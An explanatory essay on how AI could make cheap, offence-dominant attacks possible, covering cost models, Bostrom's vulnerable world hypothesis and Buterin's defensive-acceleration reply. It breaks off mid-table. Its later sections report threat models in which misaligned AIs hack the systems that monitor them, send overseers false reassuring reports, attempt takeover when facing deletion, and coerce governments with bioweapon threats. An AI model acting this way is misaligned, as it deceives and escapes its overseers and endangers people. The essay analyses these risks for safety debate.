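# Cheap attacks that favour the attacker: what AI with an intelligence advantage could exploit, and how precarious that would make humanity's position

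## What makes an attack cheap and what makes it favour the attacker

Some attacks need a lot of knowledge and little else. Breaking into a computer network takes a laptop, an internet connection and someone who understands the software, and most of the expense is that person's training. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes expert knowledge cheap, so a small group that could never have hired the experts might get the same help from an AI system. A system able to act on its own might carry out the attack without the group.

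People who study AI safety disagree about how much danger follows. Some argue that humanity would be in a precarious position, because its safety would depend on nobody with access to such a system wanting to do great harm. Some critics answer that defenders will have AI too and can use it to stop the attacks. Others answer that intelligence achieves little without laboratories, factories, money and time. The dispute relies on a few ideas about cost, most of them from the study of war.

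### Startup cost and balance

An attack vector is a route by which someone can do harm, such as a pathogen, a software flaw or a drone. Vectors differ in how much money, material, people and time an attacker needs before a first attack is possible. Murphy and Stone (2025) write in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that an attacker can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, while a new biological weapon requires access to a laboratory and a radiological one requires radioactive material, which governments can control. Cyberattacks also require skill, and Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled people has held down their number, since vulnerable companies are plentiful. AI could remove that shortage.

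An attack's cost is different from the offence-defence balance, which compares that cost with the cost of defending against the attack. An attack is offence-dominant if it costs less than the defence and defence-dominant if it costs more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of attackers and defenders who both buy AI, treats the two separately. The attacker pays a fixed sum *F* once to adopt AI, then a price for each unit it uses. A separate part of the model covers how well those units work against the defender's. The attacker never starts if *F* is larger than anything it stands to gain, however well its AI would have worked.

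An attack can be cheap without favouring the attacker. For example, almost anyone could run a program that guesses a six-digit code by trying a thousand codes a second, and it would get through all million in about 17 minutes. But a lock that permits only five tries an hour would make this take nearly 23 years, and the lock costs next to nothing. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions such lockouts as one way defenders control the speed of an attack.

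Missile attacks on warships show the reverse. They are expensive, and they can favour the attacker all the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a simple model in which the attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender shares out *D* interceptors evenly among them:

expected hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Here *P* is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and *Q* is the chance that a missile which gets past the interceptors hits the ship. Suppose *P* is 0.9, *Q* is 1, and the defender fires one interceptor per missile. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average, and a hundred produce ten, so the defender takes more hits even though it adds an interceptor for every extra missile. Even so, no small group will try this, because it can't afford the missiles, the launchers and the means of finding a ship at sea.

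Startup cost governs how many people can attempt an attack, and the balance governs how well the defence holds once they do. The worrying attacks are cheap to start and favour the attacker. A high cost can also hide a balance that favours the attacker. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender that chooses its defences first and an attacker that then responds. In the model, once effort becomes expensive enough for the attacker, the existing defences deter it and the defender buys nothing more. That is sensible while the cost stays high, but if AI lowers it, those defences may no longer be enough.

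### From armies to AI

Lohn credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the theory of the offence-defence balance in 1978. Jervis was writing about the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. If attacking is easier than defending, every state has more to fear from the others and more reason to strike before they do. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, Jervis considered both how far money spent on attack goes against money spent on defence and how much a state gains by moving first. Later writers mostly kept the first of these. In 1998, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defined the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

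A ratio like this applies only to a particular attacker, defender and objective. An essay on the blog The Course Correct illustrates this with invented countries. Seizing half of a mountainous neighbour costs the invader three times what the defence costs, a ratio of 3:1 that favours defence. For seizing all of it, the ratio is 1:1, because the neighbour has too few people to hold every valley at once. Against a third country with a long exposed coast, the same invader spends only half as much as the defender, a ratio of 1:2. The balance changes with the invader's aim or victim even though the weapons stay the same, so the essay argues that there is no single offence-defence balance.

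Writers on computer security adopted the idea. For land war, Lohn cites the old rule of thumb that an invading force must be three times the size of the defending one, but in cyber conflict people more often believe that the attacker has the advantage. Lohn finds no consensus, however, and the difficulty of measurement is a large part of the problem. By Lohn's account, published estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by a factor of a million, so a ratio with that cost as its numerator can support almost any conclusion.

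Writing on AI uses the idea more loosely still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in general, with no ratio. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat society as a whole as the defender, on the grounds that the effects of releasing an advanced AI system reach everyone. They also observe that the same system can favour offence in one field and defence in another. That seems right, so whether AI favours the attacker depends on the kind of attack, who carries it out, against whom, and to what end.

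### When both sides spend more

AI will usually reach both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the effects do not simply cancel out when both sides get better tools.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest illustration is a wall. A country that can afford to wall off only half of its border gains little protection, because the enemy can walk around the end. Walling off the whole border gives it far more than twice as much protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the expense, and in 1940 the German army exploited the gap. They think the defence would plausibly have been notably more successful if both France and Germany had had twice the resources.

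The same logic applies to software. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker is looking for flaws it can use, and the defender is looking for flaws to repair. Each unit of effort finds one flaw, picked at random. The attacker profits only from the flaws it finds and the defender misses, which security specialists call zero-days. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender spends *D*, neither of them more than *N*, the expected number of zero-days is

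*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With 100 flaws in the system, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker who spends the same | Effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day | Attacker's cost as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 101% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 4% |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 11% |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 101% |

The last column is the offence-defence balance, written as a percentage. When both sides spend little on searching for flaws, they are about even. As both spend more, the attacker gains an advantage, because two random searches of a large pool of flaws seldom find the same ones. At the halfway point the defender has found 50 flaws, and an attacker can expect to find a zero-day for a twenty-fifth of what the defender has spent. After that, new flaws begin to run out, and the attacker's advantage shrinks because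 the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early phase "gap exploitation" and the later one "defensive saturation".

The pattern holds only if fully covering a point stops the attack there and the defender can cover every point, and these conditions may fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can meet the second condition, because interceptors packed densely enough to cover the sky would get in one another's way. They think defensive drones have a better chance of filling the air around a target, though they call this far from certain. They leave pathogens to later work. In software, programmers add new flaws all the time, so the defender has to find flaws faster than they appear. However, if both sides search with similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because a flaw that both have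 found is no use to the attacker.

Murphy and Stone add that the calculation assumes the defender spends the money. Many organisations do not, so they never reach the later, safer phase.

If the model is roughly right, better AI on both sides would make things worse for a time and better afterwards. The model does not predict how long the worse period would last or what an attacker could do during it. Such a period may be tolerable for theft or disruption, but it is much harder to accept for an attack that could kill a large part of humanity, because the defender may not survive until things improve.

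### One opening, one detection

Two sayings about attack and defence seem to contradict each other, but a little arithmetic shows that both can be true. The first is that the attacker needs only one opening, while the defender must guard them all. The second is that the attacker must get every step right, while the defender needs to notice only one. Lohn's survey of the literature lists the first among nine arguments for offensive advantage and the second among nine for defensive advantage.

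The more openings a target has, the more likely an attacker is to get through one of them. If a target has 100 openings and each gives the attacker a 1% chance of success, the chance of failing at all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of getting in, even though each opening looks well guarded. Closing 90 of the openings would reduce that chance to about 10%, while making all 100 twice as hard to get through would reduce it only to 39%.

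If an attack has ten steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of escaping notice at each one, the attack gets through only about 11% of the time, because the attacker has to escape notice at all ten (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). In Lohn's example, an intruder has to communicate with the victim's machine without setting off the firewall, install software without setting off the antivirus program, and then move data without looking unusual. A mistake at any stage can foil the attack.

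The two calculations describe different parts of the same attack. An attacker needs only one opening but must then get through every step, so extra openings help the attacker and extra steps help the defender. An intruder who has a 63% chance of getting in and then faces ten watched steps succeeds about 7% of the time. The balance depends on how many openings and steps a given attack has. Heartbleed, a software flaw that let attackers read other users' private information, was so serious because exploiting it took hardly any steps, since the servers that held the data were open to the public by design.

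These figures also suggest where AI might matter. Raise the chance of escaping notice from 80% to 95% per step, and the ten-step attack succeeds 60% of the time instead of 11%. A modest gain in skill, repeated at every step, becomes a large gain overall. (All of this assumes that the chances are independent, which they often are not. If one trick fools every alarm, ten alarms are worth little more than one.)

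An attacker's overall chance of success also depends on what happens after a failure. An attacker who can start again after being detected, with an 11% chance of success per try, will succeed at least once in twenty tries about 90% of the time. If the police stop the attacker after the first detection, the chance stays at 11%. Lohn makes the related point that more attempts give defenders more chances to trace the attacker and disrupt its operations. How much a failed attempt harms the attacker depends largely on who the attacker is.

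### People with AI, and AI on its own

An intelligence-advantaged attacker thinks better, faster or in more copies than its opponents but starts with few physical resources. It may be a person or group using AI, or a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. *AI and Cheap Weapons* similarly distinguishes between whoever commands a very powerful AI and an AI that nobody can control.

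People who use AI already have much of what an attack requires, including hands, bank accounts and postal addresses, but they lack expertise. They also have to fear the consequences, which Lohn lists as arrest and fines for criminals and retaliation for states, even bombing in response to a cyberattack. Anyone who releases a pathogen must also fear that it will spread back to them. The Course Correct describes a hypothetical state that has stockpiled pathogens for years but is held back by this fear, until the country it wants to attack builds an impenetrable wall against invasion, which makes the disease much less likely to spread back.

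A misaligned AI would lack different things than a terrorist does. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), by the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the conclusions of a small team he led that tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction. The team concluded that the AI would need four things: to adopt extinction as an objective, to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and to be able to keep going once no people were left to support it. Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe, and an AI that wanted only to do great damage or seize power could manage without some of these. Still, the second and third roughly describe what software lacks and a terrorist has from the start.

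An AI attacker would also face different risks from a human one. It can't catch a disease or be put in prison, but its operators can shut it down, delete it or retrain it. It would also have reason to avoid wrecking the power stations and chip factories it depends on, at least until it could maintain them without human help. People disagree about how cautious such an AI would be. One view is that it would wait until it was sure of winning. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on an online forum, argues that an AI which wanted to survive but expected to be deleted anyway would have good reason to attempt a takeover, even one that would probably fail. Deterrence works poorly on such an attacker, because it already expects to lose whatever a defender could threaten to take away.

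The two kinds of attacker may overlap. An AI that pays or persuades people to buy and carry things for it gains the physical help it lacked, but it also takes on the risk that one of its helpers goes to the police.

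## The case that cheap attacks would leave humanity in a precarious position

The argument that such attacks would leave humanity in a precarious position has five premises. Its supporters rarely list them in one place, but most versions depend on all of them:

1. For some weapons the main obstacle is expertise, because the materials are cheap or easy to get.
2. AI can supply the expertise.
3. Some of these weapons are offence-dominant.
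4. One successful attack may be enough to devastate civilisation.
5. Over time, someone will try.

If all five are true, humanity's position is precarious in the sense that humanity survives only as long as nobody attempts an attack or every attempt is prevented. A driver without a seat belt is in a similar position, since most journeys end safely but the driver's life depends on never crashing.

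A society can live with a weapon that favours the attacker if each attack does limited damage. A match costs almost nothing, while the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, according to the physicist Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026). Some of that money protects against accidents, but arson is still far cheaper than defending against it. Cities live with this because a fire usually destroys one building or one district, and the survivors rebuild and tighten the fire code. If one attack could kill a large part of humanity, there might be nobody left to rebuild or improve the defences.

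### Knowledge and material

Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon is of little use without the scarce material it needs. Nielsen (2025) recounts in *ASI existential risk* that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. Taylor's remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built either one, perhaps because fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs) is so hard to get. A better design from an AI system would have brought neither person closer to a weapon, because producing the material takes large industrial plants, which are expensive however capable the AI system is.

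Biological weapons depend much more on knowledge. Small groups can afford much of the equipment, which universities and companies also use for ordinary research. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman calls them the weapons of mass destruction that depend least on large amounts of physical equipment. He says the Soviet programme employed about 50,000 people but didn't develop very much, which he attributes to the technology of the time. AI might replace much of that workforce, and biotechnology has improved a great deal since. But the Soviet Union had plenty of trained people and equipment, so a shortage of experts can't have been the programme's only obstacle.

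The claim that AI can supply the expertise depends on which AI is meant. Nielsen assumes artificial superintelligence (ASI), systems that outperform people at virtually any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking such a system to design a virus and help release it. One objection he considers is that the cultist could already find everything in the scientific literature. Nielsen replies that combining scattered findings is much of what an outstanding scientist does, so a system that did this well would give real help.

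Another objection is that developers will train their systems to refuse. Nielsen answers that other people can undo the training. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an openly available language model for a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks unrestricted systems are easier to build than safe ones, because understanding nature is a fixed goal, while people have to agree on what a system should refuse and keep changing their minds.

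If superintelligence arrives and people can use an unrestricted version, it is hard to see how it could fail to give attackers the expertise they need. It is less certain that weaker systems would, because a system might explain a procedure perfectly to someone who still lacks the practical expertise to carry it out.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if building nuclear weapons had required only knowledge. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls and no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody was choosing carefully. People cannot put a ball back,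 because they cannot un-invent a technology.

Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard then discovers that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. A government that believed him could close the physics departments, but people would speculate about the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery anyway. It could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but they are everywhere.

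In the more hopeful of Bostrom's two endings, attackers destroy many cities, people abandon the rest, and governments keep order with informants, constant surveillance and executions on the spot. In the other, society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

None of this happened, because making a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of fissile material. Bostrom argues that physicists had no way to know this before the discovery. To show how lucky this was, Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity at wholesale prices. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, so the energy was not what made the first bombs expensive.

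Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In his more exact version, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
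- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, civilisation could still avoid devastation by leaving the default condition, which he thinks would take far stronger policing and global governance.

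Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the devastation comes about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | The technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off by accident, as when a physics experiment starts to convert ordinary matter into something else |
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | So many people can cause mass destruction that the few who want to are enough |
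| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful states can cause mass destruction and have strong reasons to do it |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people each do slight damage because it benefits them, and the damage adds up |

Cheap attacks by small groups belong to Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerabilities. Whether a weapon creates one depends on how easy it is to use and how much one use destroys. Bostrom compares two cases in which five people with moderate skills work for a year. If they produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, although well-funded terrorists would become much more dangerous. If they produce a pathogen that could kill billions with a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

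Bostrom's argument does not apply neatly to a misaligned AI. His default condition describes a population with a recognisably human mix of motives, and he argues from the variety of human character that a few people would choose destruction. An AI could arrive at a destructive goal in some other way, and we could not estimate how likely this was from the number of people who share that goal.

### Recipes for ruin, and vulnerability by degrees

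In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023), Nielsen calls the most dangerous kind of black ball a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple technology that one person with the right knowledge could easily make and that would threaten civilisation. He grew up expecting acid rain, the ozone hole and nuclear war to do terrible harm, but in each case people found ways to reduce the danger. The ozone hole, for example, led to the Vienna and Montreal agreements. Usually, the worse the threat, the stronger the response. Nielsen doubts that this would work against a recipe for ruin. One person could use the recipe before a response was ready. The response to the ozone hole took years of measurement and negotiation, but no single person could have destroyed the ozone layer in that time.

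His *Notes* describe an imaginary planet with a recipe for ruin that nobody suspects. The air is carbon dioxide, which smothers fires, so the inhabitants may never have seen a flame. The ground is covered in grains of magnesium, each with a thin protective coating. Magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and release its oxygen, so someone who produced a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. Ignorance is the inhabitants' main protection, so learning more chemistry would make them less safe.

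The story weakens one reason for comfort, that somebody would have noticed a recipe of this kind by now, though it doesn't make it any more likely that Earth has one. Nielsen replies similarly to people who argue that if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened by chance. Chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and an attacker who understands the subject knows where to look.

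Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He sees a continuum of positions between this and Bostrom's hypothesis. By 2026 he was arguing that people should ask how vulnerable the world is, not whether it is vulnerable.

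Nielsen says that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though keeping up the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he thinks, bioengineering plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost. He does not try to prove this last judgement. He says that he is not a biologist, and that the experts he has spoken to disagree sharply about how soon AI will be able to design viruses and other biological entities nearly from scratch.

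The case for concern is easier to defend if vulnerability is treated as a matter of degree, because nobody then has to show that there is a doomsday device anyone could build at home. If the number of people able to do catastrophic harm rises from a few governments to a few thousand laboratories, the world has become more vulnerable, even if no single invention counts as a black ball. Vulnerability also depends on things people can change, including their institutions, and on how well their immune systems cope with a given pathogen.

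### How many people would have to want it

Nielsen uses the history of Aum Shinrikyo to argue that some people do want to end the world, which many find hard to believe. Aum was a Japanese cult founded in 1987 that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Many were educated people in their twenties and thirties, and some had real expertise in science and technology. At first the leaders only predicted an apocalypse that their followers would survive. After they failed to win political power in 1990, they began trying to bring it about by setting up programmes to make chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but none had more than limited success. Most of the members did not know about the plans.

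Aum is good evidence that a wealthy and organised group can want a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about how common such groups are, because it was unusual, and Nielsen himself says most people with apocalyptic aims are not especially competent. But the argument doesn't depend on such groups being common. Bostrom reasons from the law of large numbers that if each person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, then among enough people with the means, somebody almost certainly will.

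A formula makes this precise. Suppose *E* people or groups are able to attack, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in any given year. If they decide independently and nothing changes over time, then

chance that nobody attacks in *y* years = (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

The chance of an attack reaches one half after about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years. Suppose that *P* is 1 in 100,000, so that in any year 99,999 out of 100,000 capable actors do nothing:

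| Capable actors | Chance of an attack within one year | Chance within 50 years | Time until the chance reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.5% | about 6,900 years |
| 1,000 | 1% | 39% | about 69 years |
| 100,000 | 63% | almost 100% | about 8 months |

The people in the last row are no more malicious than those in the first. There are simply more of them.

Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once biotechnology lets many individuals destroy it. He estimates the number of capable people from PubMed, a database of biomedical publications. The model gives human civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about how few people would attack. Sotos suggests this could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.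 If half of them perish in each median lifetime, only about one in 10^24 is left after 80 median lifetimes.

These results depend heavily on *P*, and nobody has a good way to measure it. The people Sotos counts have published research, so most have trained for years among colleagues who might have noticed something wrong. If AI gave the same ability to people with no laboratory experience, *E* would rise, and *P* might well change too.

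The formula also assumes that every attack succeeds. If only one attempt in ten works, it takes ten times as long for a success to become as likely as not. That time rises from 69 years to about 690 for 1,000 actors, and from 8 months to about 7 years for 100,000. Good defences therefore gain far less time when there are many attackers.

The actors are unlikely to decide independently, because people influence one another. Suppose that the 1,000 capable actors are really 100 groups of ten, and each group acts as one. If each group has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking per year, the chance of an attack within 50 years falls from 39% to about 5%. Imitation, however, raises the risk. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, everyone would be thinking about the idea and others would copy it. Such copying adds greatly to the danger if it takes hundreds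 of attacks to devastate civilisation, but hardly at all if one attack is enough.

Uncertainty about *P* matters even more. If a single *P* applies to everyone, doubt about its value raises the chance of survival. Sotos remarks that a spread in *P* lowers that chance, which is true of differences between actors, though the effect is tiny when each actor's *P* is small. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *P* is zero, perhaps because the weapon does not work, and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but with 100,000 actors the chance of an attack within a year is about 10%, where the table had 63%, and after fifty years it is still about 10%. If a year passed without an attack, people could be almost sure that *P* was zero. So the near-certainty in the table's last row holds only if we already know that the weapon works and that some people would use it.

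The yearly risk probably won't stay constant. If cheaper AI doubles the number of capable actors every five years, starting from 1,000, the chance of an attack passes one half after about 20 years, compared with 69 years if the number stays constant. If defences improve enough to halve the yearly risk every decade, starting from 1%, the total chance of an attack never rises above about 18%, however long civilisation lasts. So someone is certain to succeed eventually only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. Critics who trust in defence expect it to fall, and the formula can't be used to determine whether they are right.

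### Whether good AI could stop bad AI

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that in many scenarios well-behaved AI systems would fail to protect the world from dangerous ones. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) He argues that offence may have the advantage, that people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and that the good systems may lack the resources they need. A good AI might also have to prevent anyone from building a bad one, which is a far more aggressive task than stopping a bad one later.

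A defensive AI might be able to repair every computer in a country, but only if the owners gave it access, and owners who can't check what it is doing have good reason to refuse. The defensive AI would also have to obey the law, while an attacker's AI could spread across stolen machines and spend stolen money. But the defensive AI can work openly, with lawful funding and help from the police.

Byrnes doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He considers more drastic measures, such as forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI, or handing defence to friendly AI systems that people could no longer correct, but thinks it unlikely that anyone will carry them out. He is pessimistic about both the technology and how cautious people will be with their own AI. People could become more cautious after a frightening incident, if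 it left them time to act.

Another argument, called the single domain theorem, is that defenders cannot make up for weakness in one field with strength in others. If an attacker can win in just one field, and winning there is enough to take over, the whole defence fails. The usual advice is to build up many imperfect layers of defence, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes seldom line up. This works when an attack has to pass through every layer, but an attacker can choose a route that avoids some of them. For example, even a perfect firewall at a power company would not stop an attacker from releasing a pathogen.

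The claim is true almost by definition, because it assumes that winning in one field is enough. The disagreement is about whether any such field exists. Software seems a poor candidate as long as people can rebuild computers after an attack, although a break-in could lead to something worse. A pathogen that could kill most of humanity would be a much stronger candidate. Defenders' average level of protection therefore matters less than their protection at the weakest point where one failure would be fatal.

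### Threats from an AI that cannot fall ill

An AI acting for itself might get more from threatening a biological attack than from carrying one out. Shulman describes how this could happen, assuming that many AI systems have become misaligned and are willing to act together. He starts with computer security. Every tool for training, monitoring or restraining an AI runs on computers, so a system that broke into those computers could remove the restraints and keep producing reassuring reports. Shulman thinks people may lose at this point, long before anyone sees a robot army.

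The systems would then have great intelligence but little physical power. Shulman expects them to start with things that require much knowledge and little equipment, such as stealing money online and hiring people with it, or designing a biological weapon. An AI able to kill most people would, in his words, be "playing at the level of the superpowers". A government that might otherwise bomb the data centres running a misbehaving AI would hesitate if most of its citizens might die as a result. The AI could also develop a countermeasure to its weapon and offer it to those who surrendered, or promise advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind.

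Patel objects that giving in would lead to the government losing all power to an AI, and that it ought to prefer losing most of its population. Shulman replies that people choosing between certain death now and a promise that might be true could well accept the promise. He does not think the threat would be enough for a complete takeover, but it could deter many countermeasures while the AI built up its strength.

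Besides being immune to disease, an AI might not mind losing some of its copies. Shulman notes that developers constantly create and delete copies during training, so an AI whose goals survived that process may care little about any particular copy, as long as some remain to pursue them. The arithmetic of many actors does not apply to such copies, because a million copies of one model are likely to share the same goals. They are much more like one attacker with unknown intentions than like a million people who each decide separately.

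As long as the AI needed human workers to keep it running, its threat would resemble a nuclear power's threat to start a war it could not survive. The threat might frighten an opponent, but the AI would have a strong reason never to carry it out.

Shulman thinks the prospect of mutual destruction would restrain the AI only until it had equipment that could rebuild industry without human help. He calls that a very extreme technological demand, because making chips today relies on huge supply chains, and the AI would probably have to invent more compact ways of manufacturing first.

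## The case that defence can be made to win

Many critics of this argument accept that some attacks favour the attacker today, but think people can change that by building the right defences early enough. The best-known version comes from Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes defensive acceleration, which means continuing to develop technology quickly but favouring tools that protect over tools that harm. He wants these tools to work without giving more power to a central authority, so the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it when the Nazis surrounded it. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and he hopes technology can give other countries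 similar protection.

The programme differs from Bostrom's remedy, which was much stronger policing and global governance. Buterin objects that the danger often comes from central authorities themselves. He says Covid, for example, may have started with research that major governments funded. A powerful AI could also take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. He would therefore put more effort into protecting potential victims than into hunting down attackers.

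The Course Correct criticises the programme but also gives one of the better arguments for it. Engineers usually make a technology safe by releasing an early version, watching what goes wrong and fixing it, but nobody can safely test a misaligned superintelligence or a pandemic this way. Dangerous inventions are also hard to predict, but a defence can help even against an attack nobody predicted. For example, regulating every machine that makes DNA would be hard, but if everyone could get vaccines and treatments quickly, it would be harder to start a pandemic.

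Buterin says the most compelling criticism he received was that all this may take too long. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people will have to slow down the bad technologies as well as speed up the good ones. The first of his two suggestions for doing so is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

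If that were not enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies signed a permission each week, and the permission would cover every chip or none. Any one of the three could therefore stop all the chips, but could not exempt an ally's. Buterin expects armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, to demand exemptions from rules like these.

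### The reply to AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI gains people's trust and covers much of the land with factories and solar panels. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that such an AI could exist by then. He objects that the AI 2027 scenario has the AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though it includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He estimates that clean air, instant testing and stronger immunity could together cut the spread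 of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20.

Buterin expects that a biological war would harm people, but he argues that the defences only need to make it likely that an attack would partly fail, because an AI that already held a powerful position would then have a strong reason not to try. This seems right for an AI that could get most of what it wanted by waiting, but not for one that expected to be deleted anyway, or for a doomsday cult.

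Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most security specialists. An attacker would find many flaws if only he had a superhuman tool for finding them. But if everyone had the tool, programmers would run it on their own code before releasing it, and the attacker would find little left. Buterin expects some flaws to remain where it is hard to specify exactly what a program should do, and in unimportant software that nobody pays to perfect. He thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they could not write secure code for such systems, Buterin says, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario supposes.

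The AI might also persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin would counter this by giving everyone a personal AI, running on their own device and loyal to them, that checks what they are told. He admits this would be hard to do quickly but thinks it might be enough to start with politicians, civil servants and key programmers.

He says the personal AI could be slightly less intelligent than the AI doing the persuading. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a post on an online forum, argues that a defending AI would need broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it faces. The post allows that the defender might need them at a lower level, so the two claims are compatible. But if the post is right, a simple spam filter would not protect anyone from a superhuman persuader.

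Buterin's argument is strongest if the attacker waits until it has rebuilt the economy. Designing a pathogen takes mostly thought, but defenders would need factories and workers to fit the world's buildings with filters. An AI that made threats before it had robots, as Shulman imagines, would face only the defences that people had already built. Buterin says his argument is speculative and gets stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive.

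### Running out of openings

The AI researcher Richard Socher, in *AI Safety Paradox*, gives a more general reason to expect cheap intelligence to help defenders. He assumes that a system has a large but finite number of openings. If the defender's budget is *B* and it costs *c* to deal with each opening, the defender can deal with

*N* = *B* / *c*

of them. As AI makes *c* smaller, *N* grows until it covers every opening. After that, the attacker's own cheap AI has nothing to find.

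Suppose a system has 10,000 openings. If each costs $10,000 to find and close, closing them all costs $100 million, which few organisations would pay. At $100 each, the total is $1 million. The table adds an attacker to Socher's model. The defender has $2 million and the attacker has $50,000. Both pay the same price per opening, and each picks openings at random.

| Cost per opening | Openings the defender closes | Openings the attacker finds | Of these, still open on average |
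|---|---|---|---|
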